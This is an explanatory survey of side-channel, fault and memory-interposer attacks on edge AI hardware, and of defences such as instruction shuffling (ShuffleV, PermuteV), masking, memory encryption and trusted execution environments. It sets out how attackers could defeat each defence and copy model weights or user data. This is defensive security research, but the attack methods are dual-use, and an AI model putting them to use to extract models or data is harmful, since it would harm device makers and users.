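Dummy instructions can fail to hide a model's weights if they make the running time vary. Narkthong, Luo and Xu (2025) showed this in *ShuffleV* by attacking Ibex, an open-source processor for small devices, in a mode that inserts them at random. Some were divisions, which take 37 clock cycles, while others took only one or two, so the traces fell into a few groups by length. The researchers recorded 10,000 traces to find the groups, then collected 100,000 of similar length, in which the real operations often lined up. From these they recovered all five weights in their test. The dummy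 instructions made the processor 37.5% slower.

### Shuffling a dot product

A dot product multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

The terms can be added in any order without changing the total. A normal processor always handles w₃x₃ third, so the attacker can find its signal at the same moment in every trace. If the processor picks a new random order each time, w₃x₃ is third in only a quarter of the traces. In the others, that moment contains the signal of a different term.

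Shuffling across N possible positions reduces the correlation at any one moment from ρ to ρ/N, so the attacker needs N² times as many traces. If the attacker instead adds up the signal from all N positions, the sum always contains the target term, along with N − 1 others that act as noise. The correlation then falls only to ρ/√N, and the attacker needs N times as many traces. Nagpal describes this summing as the standard attack on shuffling. The table applies both rules to a target that would need 2,800 traces without shuffling.

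| Positions | Traces needed at a single moment | Traces needed after adding up all positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 717,000 | 45,000 |
| 256 | 183 million | 717,000 |

A shuffling defence tested only against the simpler attack may therefore look much stronger than it is. In practice, finding all the positions can be difficult, and Nagpal considers shuffling effective when combined with other defences.

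The processor must also keep the order secret. One method that takes little computation is to start at a random term and continue in the usual order, wrapping around at the end, but this gives a sum of 16 terms only 16 possible orders, compared with about 21 trillion for a full shuffle. The usual way to produce a full shuffle is the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which repeatedly swaps an item with the one at a random position. Nagpal warns that careless ways of picking that position can leak information through their timing or make some orders more likely than others. An attacker with a profile may also be able to work out the order from the memory addresses the processor uses.

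*Make Shuffling Great Again* proposes a side-channel-resistant version of Fisher–Yates and uses it to protect a neural network. With the defence on, correlation analysis could not separate the correct weights from the wrong ones after 50,000 traces, ten times the 5,000 collected from the unprotected network. Shuffling 16 operations should by itself multiply the number of traces needed at a single moment by 256, so the attack's failure is unsurprising and does not show how many traces would be enough.

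Shuffling one operation is not enough if the same value also leaks elsewhere. For example, a device might calculate a layer's neurons in random order but then read their outputs in a fixed order at the start of the next layer. An attacker could target the second step instead. Nagpal calls it pointless to protect only one of the places where a value leaks.

### ShuffleV: reordering instructions

ShuffleV is a modified Ibex processor that shuffles the order of a program's instructions while the program runs. It keeps several instructions in a small buffer, executes a random one that is ready and fetches another to take its place. An instruction is ready when it doesn't depend on the result of any other instruction still in the buffer. The processor does this for any program, so developers do not have to change or recompile their software.

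Narkthong and colleagues built it on a reconfigurable chip running at 50 MHz and attacked a five-term dot product using up to a million traces. The attacker knew the inputs and had a signal marking the exact start of the calculation. The circuit size in the table is the number of look-up tables, the small units from which a reconfigurable chip builds its logic. This number includes the rest of the test system.

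| Processor | Traces needed to recover weights | Extra running time | Extra circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex, unprotected | 150 to 670 | None | None |
| Ibex with dummy instructions | 10,000 to 37,000 | 37.5% | 2.4% |
| ShuffleV, four-instruction buffer | 45,000 to 130,000 to narrow the first four to five candidates; fifth weight not found | 13.7% | 23.4% |
| ShuffleV with dummy instructions | None found with a million | 41.8% | 23.0% |

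The first weights were easier to find because the processor had executed only a few instructions since the start signal and could have done little to shuffle them. Narkthong and colleagues argue that a real attacker would not have such an exact signal. But an attacker might be able to align the traces to a recognisable pattern just before a later weight, which could make that weight as easy to find as the first ones.

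The shuffling increased the running time of complete image classifiers by 9% to 13%. Energy use for a small test network rose by 14%, from 3.24 to 3.69 millijoules per inference, or by 22% with dummy instructions. The smallest of these classifiers took 726 million clock cycles, or about 15 seconds at 50 MHz. If the attacker had to wait for each full inference to finish, collecting a million traces would take 168 days. An attacker who could restart the device after the first layer would need much less time.

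The million-trace result covers ordinary correlation analysis, which does not add up the signal from different positions. ShuffleV moved the multiply-and-add instructions of a neural network by roughly 13 cycles in one direction and 19 in the other. An attacker who added up the signal over that 33-cycle window might need about 33 times as many traces as on the unprotected processor, or 5,000 to 22,000. The estimate is rough because neighbouring operations in a dot product are not independent, but it is far enough below a million to be worth testing.

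ShuffleV also leaves the running totals of an ordinary dot product unchanged. Each addition uses the previous total, so the processor cannot reorder the additions. The attacker can still predict every running total and only has to find out when it appears.

### PermuteV: reordering the terms themselves

*PermuteV*, a later design from the same laboratory, shuffles the terms of the dot product instead of individual instructions, which changes the running totals. If the products are 3, 6, 15 and 21, adding them in order gives totals of 3, 9, 24 and 45, while starting with the last two gives 15, 36, 39 and 45. An attacker who doesn't know the order cannot predict the running totals before the final one.

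Fully shuffling the terms of a long sum would need a lot of extra circuitry, so PermuteV picks a random starting point, goes through the terms in blocks of four or eight, and shuffles only within each block. This also keeps memory accesses close together, which helps processors that fetch data in advance. A modified compiler finds loops whose steps can safely be reordered and translates them into special instructions, so the developer has to recompile the program but not rewrite it.

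In a test on a 16-term sum, an attacker needed between 22 and 1,100 traces to recover each weight from the unprotected processor. With blocks of four, an attacker who had a million traces and already knew all the weights before the one being attacked recovered 10 of the 16. With blocks of eight, the same attacker recovered four weights. An attacker who did not know the earlier weights recovered only the first, because a mistake in one weight spoils the predictions for those that follow. The protection was stronger for longer sums, and with 48 terms or more, blocks of four worked as well as blocks of eight.

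Blocks of four made the test system 4.1% larger and blocks of eight 6.4% larger, much less than ShuffleV's 23.4%. *PermuteV* describes the effect on speed as negligible because the loop has the same number of instructions as before, but gives no measured running times.

The random starting point may be a weakness. With 16 terms and blocks of four, PermuteV can produce at most 5.3 million orders, compared with 21 trillion for a full shuffle. If an attacker could work out the starting point from each trace, every term would have only four possible positions. By adding up the signal from those four positions, the attacker might need only about four times as many traces as with no protection.

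An attacker who can choose the inputs may have an even simpler method, which is to set all but one of them to zero. If only x₃ is non-zero, the final total is w₃x₃ plus any fixed bias, whatever the order, and the processor stores it at the end of every run. The attacker can then use ordinary correlation analysis on w₃. BarraCUDA and Kraken, the attacks on Nvidia's Jetson boards, used zeros in a similar way to isolate one weight in a group of four. PermuteV's threat model allows the attacker to manipulate inputs, but its experiment used random ones. The method would be harder to use in deeper layers, where the attacker does not control the inputs directly.

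### Splitting a value into random parts

Masking aims to remove the link between the signal and the secret altogether. Suppose an 8-bit processor has to work with the value 3. Its arithmetic goes back to 0 after 255, so it can pick a random number, such as 200, and store the value as two parts:

200 + 59 = 259, which becomes 3 after subtracting 256

On the next run, it might use 17 and 242, which also add up to 259. Each part on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255. Traces of just one part therefore contain no information about the 3, however many the attacker records.

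The processor can multiply each part by a weight separately. If the weight is 5, it calculates 5 × 200 = 1,000, which becomes 232, and 5 × 59 = 295, which becomes 39. The two results add up to 271, which becomes 15, the correct answer. The processor can compute a whole dot product this way without putting the parts together. Convolutional and fully connected layers consist mainly of dot products, so masking their inputs roughly doubles the number of multiplications.

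Splitting only the inputs does not fully hide the weights. If a weight is 4, for example, the last two bits of every product are zero, whatever random part the processor multiplies. To hide both, the processor has to split the weight as well:

(w₁ + w₂) × (x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂

Each multiplication has then become four.

### The cost of activation functions

Activation functions are harder to mask because the processor cannot apply them to each part separately. Suppose 3 is split into 200 and 59, which add up to 3 in 8-bit arithmetic. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, should leave 3 unchanged. But 200 stands for −56 in signed 8-bit arithmetic, so applying ReLU to the two parts gives 0 and 59, which add up to 59. Rounding causes the same problem. Halving 3 and rounding down gives 1, but doing the same to the parts gives 100 and 29, which add up to 129. Networks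 with 8-bit weights usually rescale and round their results after every layer, so even those with simple activation functions cannot avoid the problem.

To apply ReLU, an unmasked processor can read the sign of the sum from its first bit, but a masked processor has to find the sign without calculating the sum openly. It can do this one bit at a time, by working out whether each column of the addition carries a 1 into the next. Each carry requires an AND operation, which gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A masked AND needs four ordinary ANDs, for the same reason that multiplying two split values takes four multiplications, and it usually also needs a fresh random bit. Finding the sign of an 8-bit sum takes seven carries, or 28 ordinary ANDs. For the 32-bit totals that many networks use, it takes 31 carries, or 124 ANDs.

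MaskedNet, a 2020 design for a reconfigurable chip, was an early attempt to mask a neural network in hardware. In 2025, *PermuteV* still used it and a second design, BoMaNet, as the masked networks in its comparison. According to that comparison, masking increased the number of look-up tables from 20,296 to 55,508 in MaskedNet (2.7 times as many) and from 1,833 to 9,833 in BoMaNet (5.4 times). BoMaNet also needed 6.8 times as many flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits. Narkthong and colleagues put the extra running time for this kind of masking at only 3.5%, because the additional circuits work in parallel.

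Masking a general-purpose processor may require less extra circuitry. Narkthong and colleagues cite a masked version of V-scale, another small open-source processor, in which the logic grew by a factor of 1.59 and the registers by 1.84. But its designers tested it on an encryption program, so the results do not show how fast or secure a neural network would be on it.

### Putting the parts back together

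An attacker can defeat masking by combining the signals from the two parts. In an example from Nagpal, a device splits an 8-bit value by exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ. Let h₁ and h₂ be the numbers of 1s in the two parts. Each averages 4, and the attacker calculates

(h₁ − 4) × (h₂ − 4)

Without noise, this product has a correlation of −0.35 with the number of 1s in the secret value. A negative correlation identifies the secret as well as a positive one of the same size, so by the 28/ρ² rule, about 230 traces would be enough. Adding h₁ and h₂ instead would give a correlation of zero. If the device handles both parts at the same instant, the attacker can measure only their sum, but squaring it gives a correlation of −0.04, which requires about 17,500 traces.

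Noise makes masking much stronger. Suppose noise reduces the correlation for an unmasked value from 1 to 0.1. It affects both factors in the product above, so the correlation for the masked value falls from 0.35 to 0.35 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0035. An attacker then needs 2,800 traces for the unmasked value and about 2.3 million for the masked one. Splitting the value into three parts would add another factor of 0.1. Bottinelli and Bos (2015), in *Computational Aspects of Correlation Power Analysis*, write that advanced attacks on protected ciphers often have to process many millions of traces.

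The attacker also has to find the two moments when the device uses the parts. If a trace has 10,000 samples, the attacker has about 50 million pairs to try. Shuffling makes this search harder, which is one reason designers combine it with masking.

An attacker with one recording and a good profile may be able to read each part directly and add the parts together. If the attacker identifies each part correctly 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time. If noise lowers the accuracy for each part to 50%, both are right only 25% of the time.

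Masked inputs are easier to recover from a single trace in neural networks than in ciphers, because neural networks use the same input repeatedly. In a first layer with 200 neurons, a masked processor multiplies each part of an input value, x₁ and x₂, by 200 weights. The attack that recovered inputs from a microcontroller needed only 20 such multiplications when the weights were known. An attacker could in principle use it to find x₁ and x₂ separately from the same trace and add them. To prevent this, the processor would have to pick new random parts many times within a single layer, which takes more time and more random numbers. Testing a masked network against this attack would be more useful to a medical device maker than measuring the network's weights again.

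### The secrets each defence protects

None of these defences protects a network's architecture, weights, inputs and outputs equally well.

| Defence | Secrets it helps to protect | An attack that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and jamming | Inputs and outputs that appear once; architecture against a brief visitor | Averaging many runs, or a probe close to the chip |
| Dummy inferences | Mainly the architecture | Comparing many recordings to separate the real network from changing dummies |
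| Shuffling | Weights, and inputs if the attack depends on knowing the order | Adding up all positions, or setting all but one input to zero |
| Masking | Weights, inputs and intermediate values | Combining the signals of the parts, or reading both from one clear trace |

Shuffling and masking do little to hide a model's architecture. A shuffled layer still performs the same number of operations, and a masked layer takes longer by a predictable amount. An attacker with an antenna could train on a protected copy and learn to recognize its layers from their emissions.

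Shuffling can help against an attacker with a single trace. The microcontroller attack on inputs works because the attacker knows which weight the processor uses at each moment, and a random order hides this. Shuffling may help less against an attacker who learns from the whole recording, as in the Raspberry Pi attack, because that attacker does not need to know exactly when each multiplication happens.

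Outputs are difficult to mask all the way to the end because the device eventually has to act on them. For example, a language model's last step multiplies a hidden state by a public matrix of weights, and it could be masked by splitting the hidden state in two and multiplying each part separately. On the Raspberry Pi, that might lengthen the step from 22.5 to 45 milliseconds per token, and the program would also have to switch to arithmetic suited to masking. But the program must then find the highest of 128,256 scores, which is as hard to mask as ReLU, and it uses the chosen token unmasked to generate the next one.

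### Why parallel chips need something else

ShuffleV and PermuteV protect processors that do one operation at a time. *No TPU Left Behind* points out that shuffling neurons or multiplications does not suit GPUs and TPUs, which do many operations at once. A chip with 4,096 multipliers, for example, finishes a layer of 40,960 multiplications in ten steps. Swapping multiplications within a step barely changes the total signal, and swapping the steps gives each multiplication only ten possible positions, whereas a small processor that does them one by one could have thousands. An attacker who adds up the signal from all ten positions would need about ten times as many traces as without shuffling.

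Masking has no such limit in principle, but efficient versions need special circuits for the activation functions. A company that buys its accelerators from Google or Nvidia cannot add these circuits. It could mask the dot products in software and send the rest to the main processor, but data would then have to move back and forth after every layer. The alternative for the Edge TPU is to train several interchangeable sets of weights, which requires no change to the chip. When the sets were very different, this method lowered the leakage score below the detection threshold for most of a network, although the protected layers of two larger networks stayed well above it.

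## What a captured device gives away

An attacker who can keep and open a device may not need to interpret power traces or emissions. The model has to move from storage to the chip that runs it, and if it is unencrypted on any part of that route, the attacker can copy it.

### Recording a model as it loads

In *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, a master's thesis at the University of Lübeck, Treff (2021) tried both approaches on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. This accelerator plugs into the USB port of a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi. When the computer loads a network onto the stick, it sends the whole network over USB in one burst. Treff's attacker records this traffic without having to run any inferences, and can restart the set-up instead of waiting for it to happen.

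The data was unencrypted, but Intel had not documented its format. Treff worked out the format from the source code of Intel's software and from the data itself. The data contains the network's operations and their settings, followed by all the weights. For a handwritten-digit classifier, the data came to 6.6 megabytes, which USB 3.0 can transfer in about a hundredth of a second at its nominal speed.

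Treff rebuilt the classifier from the recording and ran the original and the copy on 70,000 images. They disagreed on only one, an ambiguous 9. The original gave 49.95% to "4" and 48.41% to "9", while the copy put "9" slightly ahead. That image was among the 10,000 test images, on which the original was right 99.26% of the time and the copy 99.27%. Treff attributes the difference to rounding and describes the recovery as perfect. Treff rebuilt only a few small networks. A network with unfamiliar operations would take longer to decode, but its weights would still be in the recording.

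Measuring the stick's power use and emissions revealed much less. In a single trace, Treff could see peaks for the convolutional layers, the pooling layers and the larger of two fully connected layers, but the smaller one was hardly visible. Fully connected and convolutional layers also looked alike, because Intel's software converts one into the other. Treff identified the peaks by running shortened versions of a known network, so an attacker facing an unknown one would first have to learn the patterns on another stick. Statistical analysis failed to recover even one weight. Treff ran out of time to find out why, but the oscilloscope's 30 MHz limit may have contributed.

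The weakness also affects devices other than USB sticks. Treff also describes Hermes, a 2021 attack that recovered a network's architecture and weights from the unencrypted traffic between a computer's main processor and its GPU. By contrast, BarraCUDA needed days of recording to read just two layers.

### Storage, debug ports and memory

It may be easiest to copy a model from the device's storage. If the maker leaves the model as an ordinary file on a memory card or flash chip, an attacker can read it without switching the device on. An attacker can also use a debug port, which engineers use during development to load programs and inspect memory, if the maker leaves it enabled. The attacker in *CSI NN*, the 2019 attack on microcontrollers, measured emissions because the maker had blocked these routes. Oesch and colleagues add that an attacker can learn from software copied from one device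 how that device communicates with others, which helps the attacker target devices they do not hold.

Even when the stored file is encrypted, the processor may decrypt it into separate memory chips. Isakov and colleagues describe recording the model on the wires between memory and processor while the device runs an inference. An attacker has many chances to do this with a language model, because its weights usually do not fit inside the processor, which has to read nearly all of them again for every token. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for protected edge processors, also lists the threats of tampering with data in memory and recovering what remains in the memory chips just after the power goes off.

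Encrypting the memory hides the weights but not the pattern in which the processor reads them. Suppose a layer writes 512 numbers to memory, and the processor then reads 65,536 encrypted bytes of weights for the next layer. If each weight takes one byte and every input connects to every neuron, the next layer has 65,536 / 512 = 128 neurons. The device can keep moving data around to hide the addresses, but Isakov and colleagues point out that the timing still reveals the architecture. To hide the timing too, the device has to fetch weights early or add fake reads, which can use extra time and energy.

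The device must also encrypt the intermediate results it writes to memory, because an attacker can use them to calculate weights. For example, suppose a neuron has 100 weights and no bias, and the attacker can read its inputs and the weighted sum it computes from them. Each inference gives the attacker one equation with 100 unknowns. After 100 inferences on sufficiently different inputs, they can solve for all the weights, apart from rounding errors. Most of the attacks based on emissions needed far more measurements.

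### Changing the answer with a fault

An attacker can also induce a fault, which means disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake. The mistake is often a flipped bit, and its effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose a road-sign classifier stores its scores as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and gives 90 to "stop" and 20 to "speed limit". In binary, 20 is 00010100. Flipping the last bit raises it to 21, which is still below 90, but flipping the first bit raises it to 148, and the classifier then reports a speed limit.

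Isakov and colleagues describe a published experiment called DeepLaser, in which researchers opened a chip's packaging and used a laser to flip bits in the last layer's activation function, which made the network misclassify its input. Isakov and colleagues give no success rate. They also cite two studies that found that networks tolerate random errors well but are very sensitive to a few carefully chosen bit flips.

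Faults are more useful to someone who has stolen a camera for getting past its protections than for making it misread a sign, which gains them little once the camera is in their possession. For example, a device may check whether a program is genuine before running it, and a fault at that moment can make the processor skip the check. Oesch and colleagues mention disturbing the power supply as one way attackers get around software defences to copy a device's firmware.

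### Following a model through the device

The matching protections each cover only part of the model's route.

| Where the model is | Main protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted file, with the key held in hardware | The size of the file |
| Start-up | Checks that only approved software runs | Flaws in the approved software |
| Main memory | Memory encryption | The pattern of reads and writes; without encryption, all the weights |
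| Connection to an accelerator | Encrypted link | The timing and amount of data; without encryption, all the weights |
| Inside the computing chip | Trusted execution environment against other software; masking against measurement | Weights in the clear, unless masked, and the signals they produce |

Encrypting the stored model achieves little if the key is stored beside it. Makers can instead put the key in a secure element or a Trusted Platform Module, which are chips or circuits designed to use a key without releasing it. An attacker who cannot read the key may still try to run their own program on the device and have it request the decrypted model. Verified start-up is meant to prevent this. Permanent code in the chip checks the digital signature of the first program, which checks the next, and so on. The device also has to reject outdated programs, which may have valid signatures but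 known flaws.

These protections can fail. Starbleed, a 2020 attack cited by Oesch and colleagues, broke the encryption and authentication of the design files for two families of Xilinx reconfigurable chips. The attacker needed access only to the interface through which the chip receives its design. Even when that encryption is secure, it does not protect weights that the chip loads from separate memory.

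A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor isolated from the rest of the device's software. It can run sensitive code and control who receives a model. The device first proves to the model's owner that it is running approved software, a process called attestation, and only then receives the decryption key. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) note in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that many microcontrollers lack full support for such environments.

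On larger edge chips, the trusted execution environment usually has too little memory for a whole network. The DarkneTZ design therefore protects only selected layers and leaves the others exposed. Slalom keeps a small part of the work inside the environment and sends the heavy multiplications to an ordinary accelerator. It can check the results and hide the inputs, but the accelerator still receives the weights unencrypted. A trusted execution environment on the Raspberry Pi would not have stopped Treff from recording the weights on their way to the USB stick, because they would still have been sent unencrypted.

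Owners can also lose a protection after buying a device. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that a firmware update had silently turned off memory encryption on AMD's consumer Ryzen processors, though it still worked on the Pro versions. A company that builds edge devices around ordinary PC processors would need to check that memory encryption still works after each update.

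### Recent attacks on trusted execution environments

In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke the main trusted execution environments for servers by using interposers, cheap devices that sit between a memory module and its socket. The interposer used in Battering RAM, a 2025 attack, costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail, another attack from 2025, to the way these processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. If a program repeatedly stores a yes or a no at one address, an eavesdropper sees two encrypted patterns there. Once they know which pattern means yes, they can read every later answer without the key. Intel's older protection for consumer PCs resisted such attacks because it varied the encryption on every write.

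Reading weights this way would be harder. The AES cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a block of sixteen 8-bit weights has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to list. But an attacker who can steal a key or switch off a protection does not have to guess the weights.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) switched off a protection with an interposer built from $159 worth of parts. The interposer makes the memory silently discard a new value, so the processor later reads the old one. The old value still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check whether it is the latest. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs one brief visit to install the interposer.

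On Intel's TDX system, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so ten attempts would all fail only about once in a thousand. They then copied the machine's memory unencrypted and restored the original data to hide the intrusion. The copy would have included any model running in that machine. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), they demonstrated the attack only in TDX's default mode.

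They also got a virtual machine they controlled to pass attestation as a trusted one, including in TDX's stronger mode. An owner who relies on attestation to decide who receives a model could therefore send the decryption key straight to the attacker.

The table separates these server results from attacks on edge chips and PCs.

| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLKSCREW, 2017 | Arm TrustZone, used in phones and other edge devices | Control of the processor's power settings through software | Broke the isolation by inducing faults |
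| Plundervolt, 2020 | Intel SGX, on PC processors | The same | Broke the isolation by inducing faults |
| Starbleed, 2020 | Older Xilinx reconfigurable chips, including some used at the edge | The configuration interface | Broke the encryption and authentication of chip designs |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | An interposer and control of the software | Extracted secrets from protected memory |
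| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | An interposer that only listens | Extracted secrets from encrypted traffic |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | An interposer and control of the software | Copied protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX |

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday laptops and phones need not worry about DDRop. Many edge devices have their memory soldered to the board, so an interposer made for a server's memory socket would not fit. But if a device does not encrypt its memory, an attacker can still record the weights directly.

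### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD do not claim that their server protections withstand these attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD rules out a fix for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope for its processors. SecurityWeek reports that both companies said the same about Battering RAM.

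Excluding physical attacks makes some sense in a guarded data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that the system protects against the cloud company's software but relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the chip. On an edge device, the host may be a thief or a customer who wants to copy the model, so a product that relies on the same assumption may not be protected against its most important attacker.

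The chip makers' marketing does not always reflect this limit. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article from October 2025, reports that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all promote these protections for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. A security specialist interviewed for the article was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

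AMD takes a different position with some of its edge chips. In November 2026 it announced Versal TR, a line of processors for edge AI and other embedded uses, in a press release that TechPowerUp published as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. A second piece of silicon covers the back of the main chip and contains sensors that detect attacks. The chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this cover. The processors also detect sudden disturbances in their power supply, including ones that affect two supply lines at once.

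AMD expects to deliver samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so buyers will have to wait for independent tests. The announced features address tampering and faults, but they would not by themselves stop an attacker from measuring the chip's emissions without touching it, or from recording weights as they cross an unencrypted connection outside the chip.

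Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who deliberately triggers a device's automatic response to tampering may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor when someone needs it.

### From one device to the whole fleet

The damage from a captured device depends on what it has in common with other devices. Suppose a company sells 10,000 cameras that all use the same secret key, and extracting the key from one camera costs $50,000 in equipment and labour. An attacker who does this can decrypt the updates for every camera and may be able to impersonate any of them, for $5 per camera. If each camera has its own key, the same work compromises only one camera, and the next costs another $50,000, or somewhat less with practice.

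The company can encrypt the model once with a random key, then encrypt that key separately for each of the 10,000 cameras, under that camera's own key. At 60 bytes each, the encrypted keys would take up only 600 kilobytes in total. If a camera goes missing, the company can choose a new random key for the next update and encrypt it for every camera except that one.

The company must also keep the key that signs updates off the cameras. With digital signatures, each camera needs only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If the cameras instead shared one secret key that could both create and check authentication codes, a thief who extracted it could write an update that every camera would accept. Oesch and colleagues recommend giving devices separate credentials and limited authority, with none able to approve software for the fleet.

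Giving each device its own key does not keep the model secret once an attacker has extracted it from one device, because the devices usually all have the same weights. The company can stop sending updates to the captured camera, but it cannot take back the weights, which the attacker can sell or use to attack the other cameras.

A company could give each device a slightly different model, so that an image designed to fool one would be less likely to fool the rest. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether this would protect a fleet, because an image that fools one model often fools others trained separately. They expect the benefit to shrink as the attacker captures more devices. The company would also have to train, test and update many models instead of one.

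Another option is to lock the model so it works properly only on a device with the right key. This can stop a copied file from working properly on other hardware, but an attacker can still use the captured device itself. The lock may also be weak. Researchers later recovered information about the key in one such scheme, HPNN, from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading the key from the hardware.

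## Should edge AI be treated as exposed?

Nobody can recall model weights or private conversations once an attacker has copied them. Some security researchers therefore advise designers to assume from the start that an attacker will learn what an edge device holds. Under this assumption, a company has to work out what harm a leak would cause before it decides what to put on the device. The researchers mean it as a planning tool and are not predicting that someone will attack every camera or phone.

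### The case for assuming exposure

The argument has five steps:

1. The owner of an edge device usually cannot control who comes near it.
2. During inference, the chip normally handles weights and inputs unencrypted.
3. An attacker can buy the same hardware and prepare on it elsewhere.
4. A passive recording leaves no evidence, so the victim has no chance to respond.
5. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can learn what the device holds.

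Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher at the AI standards nonprofit Atlas Computing, concluded from the Edge TPU attack that anyone who runs a model at the edge, or on a server without physical security, has to assume that an attacker can extract its architecture through extensive probing. The reason Sencan gives in Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything* is that AI hardware "performs inference in plaintext".

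Oesch and colleagues apply the argument more broadly, under the heading "Assume Extraction". They expect that an attacker with enough resources will get something from a captured device, though it may be only an encrypted file or an imitation of the model. Alhalawani and colleagues extend the argument to users' prompts and answers, concluding from their Raspberry Pi experiments that running a model locally does not by itself keep them confidential.

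The first four steps all have exceptions. A hospital can lock an instrument in a cabinet, and a chip that uses masking never processes a sensitive value whole. An attacker who has to open the case to make a recording leaves evidence.

Preparation also depends on what the attacker can buy. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an attacker who buys the same type of hardware as the victim's and practises on it using their own neural network. The attacker then measures the victim's device to recover the raw scores that a classifier calculates before turning them into probabilities. The attack targets a function that many networks share, so the attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. The attack would be harder against a custom chip that outsiders cannot buy or program.

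The biggest gap is between steps 4 and 5. An attacker may make a recording unnoticed and still learn very little from it. The Raspberry Pi attack identified a word from a single trace, while the attacks on Jetson boards needed hundreds of thousands of traces or more to read a few layers of weights. The conclusion therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of secret.

### Thefts outside the laboratory

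There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone stealing a model or a user's data from a deployed product by measuring its power use or emissions. The hackers in the real-world breach that Oesch and colleagues cite, at the camera company Verkada, did not need to go near a camera.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that such thefts don't happen, because a successful recording leaves investigators nothing to find. A company that discovered a copy of its model on sale would struggle to tell whether the thief had used a probe, unpacked a file or bribed an employee. But the attacks are difficult and attackers have easier options, so there may have been very few. Designers have no incident rate, so they must judge the risk from experiments.

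### How well the objections hold up

Most of the attacks took place under laboratory conditions, often with bare boards, fixed clock speeds and electrical triggers. This limitation matters little for the weights or architecture of a product that the attacker can buy and take to a laboratory. It matters most for user data, which the attacker has to record at the victim's own device. Alhalawani and colleagues have not shown that a profile built on one Raspberry Pi works on another. Finished products can also be harder to measure than development boards. Ashley Kurian, who led the Edge TPU study, told Gizmodo that an attack on a smartphone should be possible but that the phone's compact design would make the signals harder to monitor.

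The equipment is expensive, and using it takes skill. Criteria for rating attacks from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, put the price of high-end oscilloscopes and electromagnetic measuring stations at €10,000 to €200,000. That could be worth paying for weights that cost millions to train, but rarely for an architecture that differs only slightly from a published design. Stealing an architecture can need only cheap equipment, though, since one attack on a graphics card used a $3 sensor. An attacker seeking user data could spread the cost over many victims if one profile worked on every device of the same type.

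Many attacks recover only part of the secret. This is a serious objection to treating the weights of large networks as exposed, because nobody has extracted a complete modern large network from an edge GPU. The objection is much weaker for small networks on microcontrollers, which researchers have copied almost perfectly, and for architectures, since the Edge TPU attack recovered nearly every layer setting. With user data, a partial leak can cause most of the harm. On the Raspberry Pi, the attacker could often tell that a conversation was about health even when the guessed word was wrong.

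Attackers can often steal a model more easily through software, for example by unpacking a phone application, than by measuring the chip. A maker with a limited budget should therefore encrypt its files and fix its passwords before it pays for masking. The ease of software theft is also a reason to treat architectures and weights as exposed. Malicious software may also be the easiest way to read a user's conversations. But a maker can fix a software flaw with an update, while the chip will keep giving off a signal. Once the software is secure, measuring that signal may be the easiest attack left.

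Many edge devices run models that anyone can download, so there is no point in hiding their architecture or weights. If a company has adapted a public model, its changes may still be valuable, and a thief can use the original to help recover them. Oesch and colleagues cite TEESlice, a study showing that attackers could use the public original to undermine designs that protected only some of a model's layers. Users still need protection when the model is public, and on the Raspberry Pi the published weights made the attack easier.

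Strong protection may also cost too much for a cheap device. Oesch and colleagues cite masked network designs with an overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times, measured as circuit area multiplied by running time. Sen and Dasgupta suggest putting light protections on simple sensors and stronger ones on the more capable gateways that connect them. Light protection is sensible for a sensor that counts cars, because its model and data are worth little. But a device's price is a poor guide to how sensitive its data is, and a cheap camera in a bedroom may need more protection than an expensive one on a factory line.

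### How evaluators rate an attack

Security evaluators score attacks with points so that designers can tell which attackers could carry them out. A higher score means that the product is harder to attack. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) gives the scoring criteria for bank cards and other products that an attacker can hold. The criteria are part of the EUCC, an EU certification scheme based on the international standard Common Criteria.

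The evaluator scores five main factors:

- **Time:** from less than an hour to more than four months.
- **Expertise:** from a layperson to experts in several fields.
- **Knowledge:** from public information to design secrets that only a few employees know.
- **Access:** the number of units the attacker needs, from fewer than 10 to more than 100.
- **Equipment:** standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that.

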